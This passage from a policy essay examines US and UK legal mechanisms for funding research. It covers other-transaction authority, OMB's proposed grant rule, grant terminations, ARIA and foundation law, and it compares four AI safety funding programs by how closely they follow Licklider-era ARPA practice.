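Congress has given some agencies a fourth option, the other transaction, which is neither a standard contract nor a grant. NASA received the first version in 1958, and DARPA received one for research in 1989 and another for prototypes in the early 1990s. The agency and the funded group negotiate most of the terms, including who owns inventions, how often the group reports, and what happens if the agency wants to stop.

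The research version suits the monitoring group if an ordinary grant or contract isn't feasible or appropriate. Under the law, the group should match the government's money where practicable, but this condition was written with companies in mind. A university laboratory could hardly raise $10 million, so the official would have to decide that matching was impracticable.

The prototype version can also cover a proof of concept. A working monitor would probably qualify, but a theoretical study of whether any monitor can be trusted probably would not. The Pentagon doesn't have to require matching money if a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part. It must still use competition as far as practicable. If it chose the group competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can pay the same group to produce it without another competition.

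Another advantage is that rejected applicants have less room to object. GAO generally reviews only whether the agency was entitled to use an other transaction, not which group it chose. This makes the other transaction the closest thing in US law to Licklider's contracts. An official could write an agreement that requires a one-page quarterly report, lets the group change its methods, and gives students six months' pay if the agency ends the award early.

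An other transaction frees the official from only some legal requirements. Ethics rules still apply, as do the limits Congress sets on what an agency may spend and by when. Only agencies with the authority can use it. Negotiating every term also takes skilled staff, and an agency that rarely does it may be slower than one that sends out a standard grant. How well the agreement protects a research group depends on how well its terms were negotiated.

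Special hiring powers matter as much as the form of the award. DARPA can appoint scientists and engineers outside the civil service rules for up to four years and extend the appointment by up to two more. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, normally for two years at a time. Ethics law still treats the university as the borrowed manager's employer, so a manager on loan from Stanford can't choose a Stanford group for funding. Part-time advisers may work up to 130 days a year and can suggest promising researchers, but their other jobs create conflicts of interest that make it hard to justify using them as program managers.

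### Executive Order 14332 and the proposed grant rule

The rules for federal grants may change soon. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, which directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the office that writes the government-wide grant rules, to make three main changes, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules*. Political appointees would review all funding announcements and discretionary grants. Every grant would include a term letting the agency end it "for convenience," a phrase from contract law. OMB would also limit what universities can charge for overhead.

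Trump's order also gives the appointees things to look for. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, another legal summary, lists racial preferences, illegal immigration, and activities that "compromise public safety or promote anti-American values."

OMB and 41 other agencies proposed the rule on May 29, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), it would add a step in which senior appointees named by each agency check applications against the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. Awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. Peer reviewers' recommendations would "remain advisory," according to the proposal text quoted in Faegre Drinker's *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations* (2026).

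Peer review was already formally advisory, since NSF officers could depart from the scores. Officials at most science agencies usually defer to the panel, but the proposal would give the decision to an appointee who would have to use independent judgment and could not simply defer.

| | Present government-wide rules | OMB's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing grants | Each agency designs its own merit review | Senior appointees review every discretionary award, and peer review is advisory |
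| Public notice | For awards open to competition | For all discretionary awards, with exceptions for national security or the national interest |
| Fixed-amount awards | Allowed | Abolished |
| Ending a grant early | If it no longer serves program goals or agency priorities | Whenever ending it is in the agency's interest |
| Length | Agencies decide | Multi-year awards encouraged |

Several of these changes would hurt trust-based funding. Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026) notes the change on public notice, which would make it harder to give a grant to one trusted group without announcing it first. Abolishing fixed-amount awards, in which the agency pays a set sum for agreed results and doesn't examine each expense, would remove the kind of grant with the least paperwork.

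Other changes might help. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), the published proposal, encourages agencies to accept short statements of interest before full applications and to make multi-year awards. Jenner & Block also notes a clause directing agencies to put rigorous, reproducible work ahead of an institution's "historical reputation or perceived prestige." An unknown safety group might welcome that clause, which is the opposite of ARPA's preference for a few leading universities.

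### What has happened to the rule

The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). OMB had planned to finalize it by October 1, but Section 157 of a short-term funding law bars the agency from finalizing the rule, or any substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026. The law passed the House 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on September 2.

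Zhang (2026), in *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*, reported that OMB's staff could probably keep working on the rule in the meantime. By then, OMB's director, Russell Vought, was saying the rule would not take effect before January 1. Agencies usually publish a rule 30 days before it takes effect, so to meet that date OMB would normally have had to publish it by December 2, while the block was still in force.

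Section 157 left Trump's order in place. In September the White House considered another order that would have let appointees, including Vought, block NIH grants. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected that OMB "should not be involved in any agency decisions on the awards of grants." By September 23, the White House was reportedly backing away from the proposal, according to the law firm Akin.

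Agencies can also adopt parts of the proposal themselves. Federal law doesn't require them to ask for public comment on most grant rules, so an agency may be able to put new terms straight into its awards. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal to its members, that the NSF dropped the provisions in its draft policy that rested only on OMB's proposal. Other agencies are still writing pieces of the rule into their own policies. AIBS wants Congress to say clearly that the block covers them too.

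Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to chair the House Appropriations Committee, insists that any final spending deal block the rule. The deal will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

As of early December, OMB has not finalized the rule, and Congress has not agreed to extend section 157, which blocks it. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, called the talks deadlocked and a government shutdown a growing possibility. Akin's latest account, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), reports that OMB has asked Congress for another short-term law, lasting to March 31, that would keep existing exceptions to last year's spending terms. It doesn't say whether section 157 is among them. If the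 block lapses, OMB could issue the rule from December 12.

### A program manager and a political appointee

A DARPA program manager and a political appointee differ in what they know, how long their decisions last, and whom they answer to. People who dislike peer review may still be tempted to support both, because either can overrule a panel of scientists.

A program manager can explain why two data points are too few, or which half of a field a panel has ignored. Some appointees are scientists, but they would have far too many grants to review to use their expertise. NIH approves something like 4,000 new grants in a normal half-year. An appointee who spent 15 minutes on each would need 1,000 hours, nearly all the working time in those six months, so they would probably end up screening titles or delegating most of the work. This could be a problem for AI safety, since OMB gives "AI-powered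 social media censorship tools" as an example of wasteful spending. Someone reading quickly might put research on filtering a chatbot's dangerous answers in the same category.

Appointees' priorities also change with the administration. A five-year award that starts in January 2027 would run for about three years after Trump leaves office, so a group studying questions that take years to answer would have to please this administration and then the next one. Program managers leave too, and a successor may drop a project, but a change of manager doesn't normally reverse the priorities of every program at once.

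The best argument for appointees is that they answer to an elected president, while nobody votes for peer reviewers or program managers. OMB argues that agencies drifted away from the purposes Congress set. It cites a 2024 report by a Senate committee's Republican staff, which found that 27% of the NSF's new grants went to diversity initiatives and other "far-left perspectives," up from 0.29% in 2021. These figures depend on how the staff classified the grants, but taxpayers can reasonably ask who would have noticed such a change.

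Supporters can also use an argument from *Science: A New Golden Age*, the July White House report in which Kratsios complained that panels let officials avoid answering for their decisions. But he wants to give reviewers golden tickets, which let someone who has studied the proposal decide whether to fund it. Under OMB's rule, a reviewer's ticket would be only advice, and an appointee who had never read the proposal could reject it.

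Critics answer that Congress is also elected, and that it created the programs and set their aims. *House Appropriations Committee Democratic Leaders Write Trump Administration* objects that the proposal never clearly sets out the president's agenda, so grants would depend on "political whim." That objection is fair even if one wants appointees to have more power. Applicants can compare a program manager's thesis with the grants that follow it, but they can't check a decision against unwritten priorities.

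The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) warns that the rule would politicize both the selection and the termination of grants. AIBS adds that OMB could not quantify the costs. In its draft analysis, OMB expects modest administrative costs and describes the benefits without measuring them.

The rule may also exceed OMB's authority. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026) argues in its comment that it does, and that it conflicts with programs Congress has told agencies to run. OMB relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets it lead the executive branch on "financial management matters." More cautiously, CRS's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) notes that this law doesn't expressly let OMB bind anyone outside the executive branch, such as a university, and that no federal court appears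 to have ruled on the question.

A public funder could separate the two kinds of discretion by having appointees choose subjects and budgets, publicly and in advance, while technical managers choose which groups to fund. A president who thought AI safety mattered less than battery research could then move the money, and voters could see it happen. Appointees would have no excuse for rejecting a group because of its politics, though they could still pressure a manager in private.

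### When the government ends a grant

Long awards are worth less if the government can end them at any time. Under the 2013 grant rules, an agency could end a grant on its own initiative only if the recipient broke its terms. OMB widened this power in 2020, and the NSF has included the broader version in its grant conditions since at least November of that year. The second Trump administration has used such clauses to end billions of dollars' worth of grants, often because they didn't fit its policies. *House Weighs Senate Funding Bill*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that courts blocked some of the cancellations because of the existing rules. OMB's proposal would strengthen agencies' legal position by letting them end a grant whenever that was in their interest.

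Researchers who lose a grant first have to work out which court can hear their case. In a 2025 case about NIH grants, the Supreme Court sent claims over the money itself to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears financial claims against the government. That court can usually award money but can't order an agency to restart a project, and a payment two years later is little use to a laboratory whose engineers have left.

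Free speech claims are different. University of California researchers, led by Neeta Thakur, sued after agencies ended grants under Trump's orders against diversity programs. An appeals court left in place an order protecting some of the grants because the government had probably punished a viewpoint. On November 16 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) warns that other courts may not follow the appeals court. Another appeals court has lifted an order against the same policies, and a third is considering Harvard's case.

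Most AI safety grants would fall on the weaker side of this line. If an agency ended the monitoring group's award because it now preferred research on faster chips, the group would have a dispute about money but no obvious free speech claim. It might have such a claim if an official wrote that the group was too critical of an AI company, so recipients should keep the agency's letters and emails. A negotiated notice period and a wind-down payment would help recipients more than a lawsuit.

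### Britain's ARIA and American foundations

Britain created its agency under a separate law, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022. The act exempts ARIA from the rules that make public bodies put large purchases out to competition, so a program director can hire a chosen company without a formal tender. It also exempts ARIA from freedom of information requests, though people can still request records held by its parent department. In the United States, DARPA has no such exemption, and its managers have funded risky research for decades while answering requests, which is some evidence that ARIA didn't need one.

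The Act also gives ARIA more stability than a US agency could have. Ministers can't dissolve it until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. They still appoint its chair and provide its money, and they can instruct it on national security grounds. ARIA must follow subsidy law when it funds companies. A later government could shrink its budget before 2032, but it would have to do so openly.

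American private foundations have the most freedom to back a group they trust, because no law requires them to advertise grants or award them competitively. But under the tax code, a foundation that mainly makes grants must pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year and pay a 1.39% tax on its investment income. It can't do business with its founders, managers or their families on terms that enrich them, and it must list its grants in a public tax return. It also can't pay for lobbying, which matters for safety work that leads to a proposed law.

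The monitoring group's university would be the simplest recipient, since foundations can give to established charities and universities with little extra paperwork. If the same researchers formed a company, the foundation would have to investigate it first, sign an agreement limiting how it could use the money, collect reports and tell the tax authorities about the grant. Before making research grants to individuals, a foundation generally needs the Internal Revenue Service to approve its selection procedure. But the regulations don't require a pool of candidates, so a foundation may pick one person who is exceptionally qualified for the work, which is close to Licklider's method.

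These rules explain part of the delay that small safety funders report. The grants that slowed down the Long-Term Future Fund were mostly for recipients and purposes that face the strictest rules under charity law. A donor can avoid most restrictions by giving through an ordinary company instead of a foundation, but then the donor gets no tax deduction and the public can't see a list of the grants.

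## Four current AI safety programs compared

The law lets ARIA and American foundations fund AI safety research much as Licklider funded computing, and it gives DARPA more freedom than most US agencies. Four programs show how far funders use that freedom: AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF launched in June 2026; ARIA's Safeguarded AI; the Alignment Project at Britain's AI Security Institute; and Coefficient Giving's 2025 open call for technical safety research, made when it was still called Open Philanthropy. A program that copied IPTO closely would have one expert making the decisions, few funded groups, long awards, freedom for researchers in their work, and light reporting.

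### How AI Forge chooses projects

In May, DARPA (2026) renamed its Information Innovation Office the Information Processing Techniques Office, the name it had in Licklider's day. AI Forge belongs to this office and has a program manager, Matthew Marge, but a council chooses what the program funds.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that runs the program's website, describes how projects are selected. Riverside Research, which administers the program, sends the call to universities that have joined a forum and passes their proposals to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each. GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, but doesn't say who sits on the council. Marge may well influence the council's decisions,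 but the published steps give him no way to overrule it, whereas Roberts overruled his principal investigators to build the ARPANET.

Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages per cycle, on one challenge. If it submits more, DARPA reads only the first that meets the rules. MIT, where Licklider funded several lines of research at once through Project MAC, must now hold an internal competition first, and an unusual idea can be rejected there before DARPA sees it. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining another university's team, which doesn't count as their own university's submission.

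The rule that no university can win more than one project in a cycle spreads opportunity widely, which would have pleased the departments that felt overlooked in the 1960s. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their abilities in June, and GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions by late August, including MIT, Berkeley and Dakota State University. The rule also makes a center of excellence almost impossible to build.

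The program's subjects also came from a group. DARPA reports that AI companies and government officials agreed on the first fifteen challenges, five each in interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA picked problems that companies neglect because solving them has no immediate commercial use, which is a good reason to fund the work publicly. Still, a list of challenges can settle disputed questions before any researcher applies. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning after release, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them bad data. DARPA's guide says the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks and asks for ways to make it secure. A researcher who thinks the military shouldn't use such systems at all would have trouble fitting that view into a proposal.

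### A year and a demonstration

In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information addressed to universities, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first cycle then limited projects to $1.5 million over 12 months, including overhead. A university that adds 50% to its direct costs for overhead would have $1 million left for research. The average IPTO contract was worth more than six times the $1.5 million limit in today's prices.

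AI Forge pays for computing on top of the main budget. Teams separately estimate the cloud computing and model credits they need, and GovSignals says there is no fixed ceiling, though teams have to justify the figure. This is the part of AI Forge that most resembles ARPA in the 1960s, when the office bought its groups machines they could not have afforded.

A year is short for the rest. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection, which suggests it expected paperwork delays. If a team takes three months to hire a postdoctoral researcher, that person has nine months to produce something. The lead researcher has to spend only 20% of their time on the project.

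Each team demonstrates its results to the Governing Council at the end of the year. Demonstration deadlines discouraged experiments on DARPA's driverless vehicle. A single final demonstration does less harm than a series, and it suits some AI Forge challenges. For example, a team can show that a sandbox contains an agent trying to escape. Demonstrating a causal explanation of a large model's behavior after a year would be much harder, and a team might settle for a convincing display on a small model.

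The case for short awards is that the problems change. Between June and the autumn, the list went from fifteen challenges to nine and gained a fourth area, assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* includes a new challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. A five-year plan based on the June list would already need changes, though IPTO made its long awards without such plans. An AI Forge team that wants to continue after a year would presumably have to fit its next project to the list at that time.

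DARPA also lets only US citizens and permanent residents lead or co-lead a project. A researcher on an H-1B visa may run the technical work but can't be named as a lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file a justification and get approval before the pitch stage. These rules make sense for people who will talk to intelligence agencies about their weak points, but less sense for the research itself, which AI Forge wants released under open licenses for anyone in the world to use. The field is short of experienced people, and the rules could exclude some of the best candidates.

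AI companies benefit from the arrangement. DARPA told universities that company representatives who join the forum may see what the universities submitted in June. According to the program's page, companies can gain credibility in national security and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Companies that help choose the questions, read what universities can do and supply the models have several ways to steer research on their own products, though nobody has shown that any has done so. The open licenses offer some protection, because a company can't keep a method to itself.

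AI Forge moved quickly at first, but awards have been slower to appear. DARPA published its request on June 1, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed the first cycle as closed by late August. In late November, the forum's home page showed no winners from that cycle and still listed October 23 as the date for a new schedule.

AI Forge's funding is modest. The Department of War announced $40 million for the program under an agreement with the NSF but did not specify the period (*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer). At $1.5 million each, that would pay for 26 projects if none of it went to administration or computing. It is too early to judge the program's results.

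### Safeguarded AI and its single idea

David Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI around his own approach to AI safety, much as Licklider built IPTO's first awards around time-sharing. ARIA published his thesis in 2024 and backed the program with £59 million.

His idea is to have an AI system prove that its work is safe, so that people don't have to trust the system. Suppose engineers want an AI system to design software that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. People first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as a voltage above some limit. The AI system then produces the software, along with a proof that, if the model is right, the chance of exceeding the limit stays below a stated figure. A separate and much simpler program checks the proof. The engineers have to trust the model, the statement of the limits and the checker,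 but not the AI system.

The thesis divided the work into three parts: mathematical and software tools for writing such models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce the designs and proofs, and trials in real applications. In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, joined as scientific director.

The main objection is that a proof covers only a mathematical model of the world. Engineers can model power grids well, but nobody can model how a new protein will act in every human body or how a population will respond to a persuasive chatbot. Some of the worst dangers people expect from AI involve systems like these last two. Supporters can answer that safe AI would still be very useful where good models exist, and that AI systems may help people write better ones. The program is a fair test of how widely this approach can be applied.

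General AI models have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2024. This makes the AI half of Dalrymple's design easier, but it weakens the argument for spending public money on training specialized proof-writing models. It helps here to have a program manager who can change a program midway, as Joshua Elliott did when he replaced four years of DARPA-funded software with a language model.

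Of the four programs, Safeguarded AI comes closest to having one expert make the decisions. Its director wrote the thesis and shaped the program, but his superior had to approve the major awards. The funded teams had less independence than Project MAC because they worked on parts of a design that someone else had chosen. ARIA also reviews projects quarterly, which looks more like DARPA after Heilmeier than like Licklider's office.

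The program depends on one person's idea, so it is vulnerable if that idea is wrong. Its teams may do good work on separate pieces, but most of the benefit depends on whether people can write accurate enough models, so ARIA is close to making a single bet. A public agency can reasonably make such a bet with £59 million when other funders are paying for other approaches, but relying on it for a country's whole safety program would be much riskier.

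ARIA's change of chief executive may help Safeguarded AI. Kathleen Fisher, who replaced Ilan Gur, once ran a DARPA program that used mathematical proof to make drone software hard to hack, and later directed the DARPA office that now runs AI Forge. She can judge Safeguarded AI's technical claims herself, which few heads of research agencies could do. But her enthusiasm for formal proof may also make her slower to notice if the approach isn't working.

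### The Alignment Project's sixty awards

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a research agenda that ranged from interpretability and AI control to cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. The institute offered £50,000 to £1 million per project and took advice from outside experts, including Bengio. In February 2026 it announced 60 projects and a second round for the summer.

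The agenda's best feature is its breadth. A cryptographer who has never met anyone in AI safety can read the list, find a problem stated in familiar terms, and apply. Few of the largest private funders offer such a person a way into the field.

Sixty projects can also represent rival views of which danger matters most, but each gets little money. The fund had reached about £27 million when the institute announced the awards. Even if it had spent everything on the first round, the average award would have been £450,000, or about $600,000, a sixteenth of the average IPTO contract in today's prices. That can support a small group for a while but not build a laboratory.

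The fund's handling of company money is worth copying. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft also contributed, but neither had a say in choosing projects. OpenAI said its money would pay for more of the projects that the institute had already vetted. A company that contributes after the projects are chosen has little chance to steer money to its preferred topic. OpenAI's share was also only about a fifth of the fund, so the fund could have continued without it.

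This protection is limited because OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business have all supported the project, so AI companies together provide more of its support than OpenAI's share suggests. If several of them withdrew before a later round, the institute would have to shrink the project or find the money elsewhere, which gives its staff a reason to avoid embarrassing a donor. The government could remove that worry by promising to replace the support of any company that leaves.

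Much as ARPA did in the 1960s, the Alignment Project lets researchers propose their own work within subjects the institute has chosen. However, it has no single decision-maker and funds more groups. It is too early to judge the results, because the first teams have had their awards for less than a year and much of the agenda is theory that could take several years to prove useful. A useful early check would be to count how many of the 60 teams were new to AI safety, and how many of those are still working on it two years after their grants end.

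### Coefficient Giving's 300 words

Open Philanthropy opened its call for technical AI safety research in February 2025, listing 21 research areas. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, or more if it received enough good applications. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of at most 300 words, and staff aimed to reply within about two weeks. Those who passed then wrote a full proposal.

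A 300-word page takes an applicant an hour or two, while a full proposal might take weeks, so the short form lets a funder turn down unsuitable ideas before people spend much time on them. Suppose 500 people apply and the funder invites 100 of them to write full proposals. If a short form takes two hours and a full proposal takes 40, the applicants spend 5,000 hours in total, compared with 20,000 if everyone had to write a full proposal. These figures are invented, but the saving would be large under most assumptions.

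But 300 words can't hold much evidence, so the first stage has the same weaknesses as the short form Fast Grants used. Reviewers can judge well whether an idea fits the call, but they have little basis for judging the applicant.

Coefficient's call could cover anything from the cost of using a model for one experiment to the start of a new research institute. This range is unusual, and it meant Coefficient could match the size of an award to what the research needed. AI Forge and the Alignment Project both cap their awards, so a group that needs a large laboratory has no reason to apply to either.

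Open Philanthropy's own grantmakers judged the applications, which is closer to Licklider's practice than using a scoring panel. But Open Philanthropy had already narrowed the choice by listing 21 areas. Someone with a promising idea about a danger it had not thought of would have had to persuade its staff to look outside the list.

The planned $40 million was only about a tenth of what the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates Coefficient gave in 2025. Even if the final amount was much higher, Coefficient probably gave most of its money in other ways. Its September call, Project Tailwind, allows far larger awards, so open competition may become more important.

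A few good papers from its grantees aren't enough to judge the open call, because Coefficient funds so much of the field that it will support many of the best papers whatever method it uses. A fair test would compare grantees who won through the call with those Coefficient found itself.

### What survives from the 1960s

Experts have kept more of their power to choose the direction of research than of their power to choose people. Dalrymple's thesis set the direction for Safeguarded AI, and the staff of the AI Security Institute and Coefficient wrote the agendas for their calls. But all four programs begin with a problem and invite proposals to solve it, whereas at IPTO an official looked for the best few people and then asked what they would like to do.

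Researchers in these programs keep some freedom over their work. Those in the Alignment Project and Coefficient's call propose their own questions and methods. AI Forge's teams choose their methods, but their subject comes from a list and their year ends with a demonstration. Whether the two grant programs keep reporting light is harder to judge from outside, because a grant agreement can include many requirements that the public call doesn't mention.

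None of the four programs gives a few groups large grants that last many years and that it expects to renew. Public funders have good reasons to spread their money more widely. It is easier to defend 60 awards to Parliament than six, and DARPA can tell members of Congress that universities in their states had a chance to win funding. But a funder with 60 teams can't follow each one as closely as IPTO followed its groups, or promise many of them continued funding.

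Some grants that Coefficient makes outside these programs, such as those to BlueDot Impact and Resolution, are closer to IPTO's practice. They are at least as large as the awards to ARPA's centers, and Coefficient chose the recipients on its own judgment. People can learn more about how trust-based funding works in AI safety today from these grants than from any of the four programs, though a private funder is under the least pressure to publish the results.

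| | AI Forge | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project | Coefficient's 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $40 million listed | £59 million | About £27 million by February 2026 | Roughly $40 million planned |
| One expert decider | No, a governing council | Mostly, a program director whose superior approves major awards | No, the institute with outside advisers | Partly, the funder's own staff |
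| Few groups | No, one entry each from well over 100 universities | Partly, separate teams on parts of one design | No, 60 projects in the first round | No, an open call in 21 areas |
| Long awards | No, 12 months | Partly, a program of several years that ARIA can cut back | No, project grants of up to £1 million | Depends on the grant |
| Freedom in the work | Methods only, on set challenges | Limited by the director's design | Yes, within a broad agenda | Yes, within the listed areas |
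| Light reporting | No, a final demonstration to the council | No, quarterly reviews | Not established | Short application, reporting not established |
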